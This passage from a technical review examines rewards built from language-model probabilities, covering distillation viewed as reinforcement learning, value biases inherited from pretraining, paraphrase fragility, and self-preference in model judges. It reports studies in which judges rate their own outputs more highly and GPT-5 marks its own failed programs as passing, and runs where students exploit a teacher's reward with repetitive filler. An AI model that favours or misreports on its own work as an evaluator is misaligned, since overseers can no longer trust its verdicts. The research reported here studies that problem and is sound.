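The high scores may overstate the model's judgment even on its own text. The model wrote one response in each pair under the ethical prompt and the other under the unethical one, so the reward could score well just by detecting which prompt produced each response. A useful control would be a rule that always chose the response written under the ethical prompt. The size of the reward does provide some further information, since GPT-4 preferred that response in 35% of pairs with a reward between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with a reward above 30.

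Liu, Bai and colleagues then trained the model on these pairs with a version of DPO that takes the size of the reward into account. On safety prompts, GPT-4 rated the trained 7B model's answers better than the original's in 55% of comparisons and worse in 8%, with the rest tied. Against a model trained with DPO on human preferences, the new model won 45% of comparisons and lost 34%. A reward whose accuracy is near chance on text the model didn't write can therefore still be useful for training, where it has to score only the model's own answers. But it falls short of a general reward model, which has to score text from any source.

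In *Inverse-Q*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2024) contrast a model that has a list of principles in its prompt with the same model without them. They move the prompted model's probabilities further in the direction the principles had moved them and train the unprompted model to match the result, rather than turning the difference into a score for whole answers. GPT-4 preferred the trained models to the originals in 57% to 62% of comparisons on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained models also won more often than they lost against the originals when those had the principles in their prompt, by 53.2% to 38.6% for Zephyr-7B. In another experiment, they contrasted a preference-trained model with its earlier version, so the new information came from preference data.

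### A teacher as the second model

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model gives its own probability for every token in it. Training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher on the student's text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is a form of reinforcement learning. Adding and subtracting the log-likelihood of any third model, the reference, turns the objective into

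average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student ‖ reference)

The first term is a log-ratio reward, and the second is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) contains the same derivation for single tokens.

The reference cancels when the two terms have equal weight, so each possible reference gives a different "reward" for the same training run. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the reference and describes the same objective as the teacher's log-likelihood plus an entropy bonus. Describing ordinary distillation as maximizing a reward therefore doesn't identify a unique reward inside the teacher.

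The choice of reference starts to matter when the reward gets a different weight, λ. The best student then has a log-probability of

log(teacher) + (λ − 1) · log(teacher/reference), plus a constant

With λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. With a higher λ, it exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference gives the first a probability of 40% while the teacher gives it 60%. With λ = 2, the student gives it 77%.

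The KL penalty did little to restrain Dense-Path REINFORCE. Its weight was 0.00001, so under the formula the optimal policy would multiply the log-ratio by about 100,000. The method's gains must therefore come from stopping training long before the policy reaches that optimum.

Yang and colleagues used a λ above 1 to combine several teachers into one student. Each teacher was a copy of that student trained with reinforcement learning in a different field, such as maths or programming. They report that the combined student outperformed every teacher in that teacher's field, and that no other method they tested achieved this. The new information came from the teachers' reinforcement learning. When the teacher was a larger model, results improved further if the reference was the teacher before its reinforcement learning. The log-ratio then contains only what that training changed, without the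 other differences between a large model and a small one. *REOPD* (2026) points out that the method applies the same λ to every token, and proposes adjusting it according to how reliable the reward is.

*D²-OPD* (2026) describes a related method that uses the change in the teacher directly as a reward for a different student. With a KL penalty of weight k, the best student is proportional to

student's original probability × (teacher after training / teacher before training)^(1/k)

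This improves on Li and colleagues' untested proposal to score a small model's outputs by their likelihood under a larger model. The division removes much of the teacher's bias toward common wordings, because most of that bias was present before the teacher's later training.

A model can also act as its own teacher when its prompt includes useful text, such as a demonstration. Yang and colleagues cite several 2026 papers on this method, called self-distillation, in which the model with the extra text teaches the same model without it. If a worked example raises the probability of the right next step from 10% to 40%, the reward for that step is a log-ratio of about 1.4. The new information comes from the example, and training stores it in the weights so that the model no longer needs the example in its prompt.

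Cui and colleagues examined what a student gains from a teacher's rewards. In their most successful run, the teacher was a version of the student that had been through reinforcement learning on maths. The student's accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the trained student solved no problems that the original student couldn't. To check this, Cui and colleagues gave the original another 768 attempts at each problem that it had failed in 256 attempts and the trained student had solved, and they checked the solutions by hand. The original solved 73 problems at least once, while the trained student solved 65.

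Another run, in which Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, went badly wrong. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote like this, but even before training, its scores relative to the student's own probabilities were highest for the student's overlong and repetitive answers. One possible reason is that a larger model is better at predicting a repeated phrase, so each repetition raises the score a little, like the filler in the blue-sky example.

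Cui and colleagues conclude that how well a teacher model writes is a poor predictor of how well it scores a student model's writing. When they kept the same teacher but didn't update the student on answers that reached the length limit, the student degenerated less and its average accuracy rose by 3.08 points.

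## Biases the reward takes over from the model

A reward built from a model's probabilities carries over their flaws, such as a teacher model's high scores for repetitive text. Li and colleagues warn of such "self-reinforcing biases". They suggest a hybrid that adds occasional corrections from people or rules to limit the damage, but they did not test it.

The same paper criticises using one language model to judge another's answers, because the model being trained can pick up the judge's stylistic biases. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the endogenous reward.

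### How a falsehood earns a reward

Next-token training raises the probability of whatever the training text contains. A sentence may be common because it is true, because many websites copied it, because it is written in a popular style, or because many people believe the same mistake. Its log-likelihood doesn't show which reason applies.

Suppose 75% of the texts answering some question repeat a myth and 25% give the correct answer. A model that has learned this text perfectly assigns the same probabilities, so with α = 1 the myth's reward is higher than the correct answer's by log 3, or about 1.1 points. Better next-token training can't fix this, because the model already imitates its sources without error. Reinforcement learning that squares the model's probabilities would raise the myth from 75% to 90%.

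Telling the model to answer as an expert may help if the training text shows that experts answer differently, but it won't help with a mistake that the experts in that text share.

Occasional corrections would have to be large. If a checker inspects 1% of answers and deducts points for the myth, each deduction must exceed 110 points to outweigh the myth's advantage of 1.1 points per answer. If the advantage were 20 points, each deduction would have to exceed 2,000. The checker must also recognise the error. A program can do that for arithmetic, but a rule that detects prejudice is much harder to write.

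### "Freedom" and "Love"

The best evidence that such leanings carry over from models into rewards comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They examined ten leading reward models, all trained on preferences, six of which started from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2. One of the ten was an updated version of the Skywork model that EndoRM roughly matched on RM-Bench.

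Each reward model scored a list of words as answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

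When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The averages of the two groups were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

This difference is relative, and the Llama-based models did not score agency words above communion words overall. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

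A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

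Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the split in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same split between agency and communion.

The pretrained result is directly relevant to the endogenous reward because the unweighted form of that reward ranks answers by log-probability. Christian and colleagues in effect measured the endogenous rewards of two pretrained models, and found leanings that reversed, as they should, when the question changed from best to worst.

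### A log-ratio that ignores junk

They also used the log-ratio between a Gemma model and a Llama model as a reward. The raw log-ratio works badly when a program searches the whole vocabulary, because it can be very large for tokens that both models would almost never write. For example, a symbol with a probability of one in a trillion under the first model and one in a billion under the second has a log-ratio of 6.9. A word that rises from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.1, although this increase would change the text people read.

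Their solution, the mixture-weighted log-ratio, multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q is its probability under the second. The word now scores 0.44, and the stray symbol scores about three billionths.

To check the formula, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and tested which of eight measures could recover those words. The mixture-weighted measure tied for best with one weighted only by the second model's probability. They preferred the mixture because, with it, swapping the two models only flips the sign of each score.

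In a comparison of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, meaning it most distinguished Llama's answers from Gemma's. "Love" came second from last, above only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. These pairs come from only ten models in two families answering one question, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be, but they show that the difference isn't limited to small models.

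### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differed in both training data and starting model. To separate the effects of the two, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. A second series of experiments used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data made the gap smaller, and by the paper's estimate, mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

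A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others did not close even after training on about 100,000 preference pairs. Two existing reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

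These results partly support Li and colleagues. Pretrained models contain evaluative leanings, which a program can read from the probabilities without preference data. But "Freedom" and "Love" are both reasonable answers, so the experiments don't show that a pretrained model can tell a better answer from a worse one. The results also count against a single general reward. Gemma and Llama learned different standards from next-token prediction, so a developer who extracts the endogenous reward chooses a set of values when choosing the model.

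Trained reward models inherit these leanings too, but training on preference data moves them somewhat away from their starting point. In Christian and colleagues' runs, the gap was widest at the beginning of this training, which the endogenous reward skips entirely. When a model trains on its own endogenous reward, the KL penalty keeps it close to the same model that supplies the reward. The penalty and the reward therefore have the same biases, and nothing in the training objective counteracts them.

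### The same meaning in different words

A language model assigns probabilities to particular tokens, so a reward based on those probabilities may also depend too much on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests this by training two kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs, one with a separate output layer and one that uses DPO's implicit reward.

Suppose both kinds of reward model learn from a preference pair to score "Yes, I agree" above "No, I disagree". With a separate output layer, the update also raises the score of "Absolutely" if the network represents it similarly to "Yes, I agree". With log-probabilities, making "Yes" more likely can make other opening words, including "Absolutely", less likely. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, the log-probability kind stays at 50%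 accuracy on tokens absent from its training data.

In a small experiment, both kinds of reward model learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement, and both scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the models with a separate output layer still scored 100%, but those based on log-probabilities scored about 2%. This is far below chance, so training had made the log-probability models prefer disagreement when the statements were reworded.

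The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate output layer | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
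| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an important exception. After training on chat, the log-probability models did about ten points better on maths and code. The paper doesn't explain why, but likelihood may be good at detecting an error in otherwise similar text, as the results on programs with bugs suggested.

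The paper also rejects the idea that rewards based on log-probabilities do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In its experiment, models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The log-probability models separated valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not write a single valid one. This is encouraging for Li and colleagues because it shows that a model's probabilities can rank answers correctly even when the model can't produce the right one. Removing the reference model did not explain the weaker results either.

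The analogy with the endogenous reward is loose because that reward needs no preference training. Pretraining exposes a model to many ways of expressing the same idea, and there is no reason to expect it to rank paraphrases backwards. The analogy is closer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for EndoRM's benchmark scores, because DPO had trained its log-probabilities in much the way the paper studies. Rewording the RM-Bench responses and scoring them again would show how much EndoRM depends on the original wording.

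### Judges and familiar text

Language models that act as judges often rate their own answers too highly, a bias researchers call self-preference. One explanation is that a judge rates text more highly when it assigns that text a high probability, as it usually does with its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 favors its own responses, using conversations in which people had chosen between two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so a judge that had only learned which style usually wins would show a similar imbalance.

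Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to test familiarity. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For most of the models, whether the judge had written the response itself made little difference. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, and most of the models they could test were small and are now old.

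*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates familiarity from quality more carefully, in a larger experiment. Judges from four open model families compared responses from the same four families, and no judge saw its own writing. The study measured how much more support a family's responses got from a judge in that family than from the other judges. Differences in quality cancel out because the responses are the same. The advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points and was positive for all four families. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the advantage.

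A judge gave the average token a probability of about 50% in responses from its own model family, compared with 25% in responses from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused that share of the bias, because good writing could be both easier to predict and more deserving of a high rating.

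Likelihood determines the endogenous reward's whole ranking, whereas it is at most one influence on a judge's verdict. With those average probabilities, a 100-token response from a related model would have a log-likelihood 69 points higher than one from an unrelated model. EndoRM's weights would shrink that advantage without removing its cause. RM-Bench could hardly have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o wrote nearly all of its responses. A better test would have EndoRM compare responses by Qwen models with equally good responses by other models.

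### Whether newer models still do this

Self-preference persists in many recent models, though its size varies greatly with the task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 0.97 places for Claude Opus 5, but a second measure based on answer scores showed almost no bias for that model. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judges of AI agents. Claude gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly.

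*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and unrelated judges as a baseline. GPT-5 favoured the older GPT-4o-mini's responses by 5.3 points more than that baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7.6 points more.

Language models can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs passed particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed program as passing if GPT-5 had written it. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so this ratio comes from a small number of mistakes. On a medical benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100, while two Llama 4 models showed no self-preference.

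Other tests found little or no self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 showed no overall self-preference when judging how agents used software tools, though it overrated itself on one measure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently favor their own model families when acting as judges.

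Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A model that can't solve a problem may write a wrong answer and then fail to notice the error, as it might if someone else had written the answer. After allowing for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remained statistically significant, although those accounted for about 90% of the measured effect. This kind of error is as serious as favouritism for the endogenous reward, because a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake will reward it.

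The evidence that familiarity causes self-preference in newer models is weaker than the evidence that self-preference exists. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to a judge's ability to recognise its own text and to the length of the response than to perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages, and the correlation between their preferences and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. That difference therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

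A model's verdict on an answer therefore seems to contain a good deal of information that isn't in the likelihood it assigns to that answer, which is a point in favour of the generative verifier. But likelihood still influences verdicts somewhat, so tests of the verifier should include pairs of responses to which the model assigns equal likelihood.
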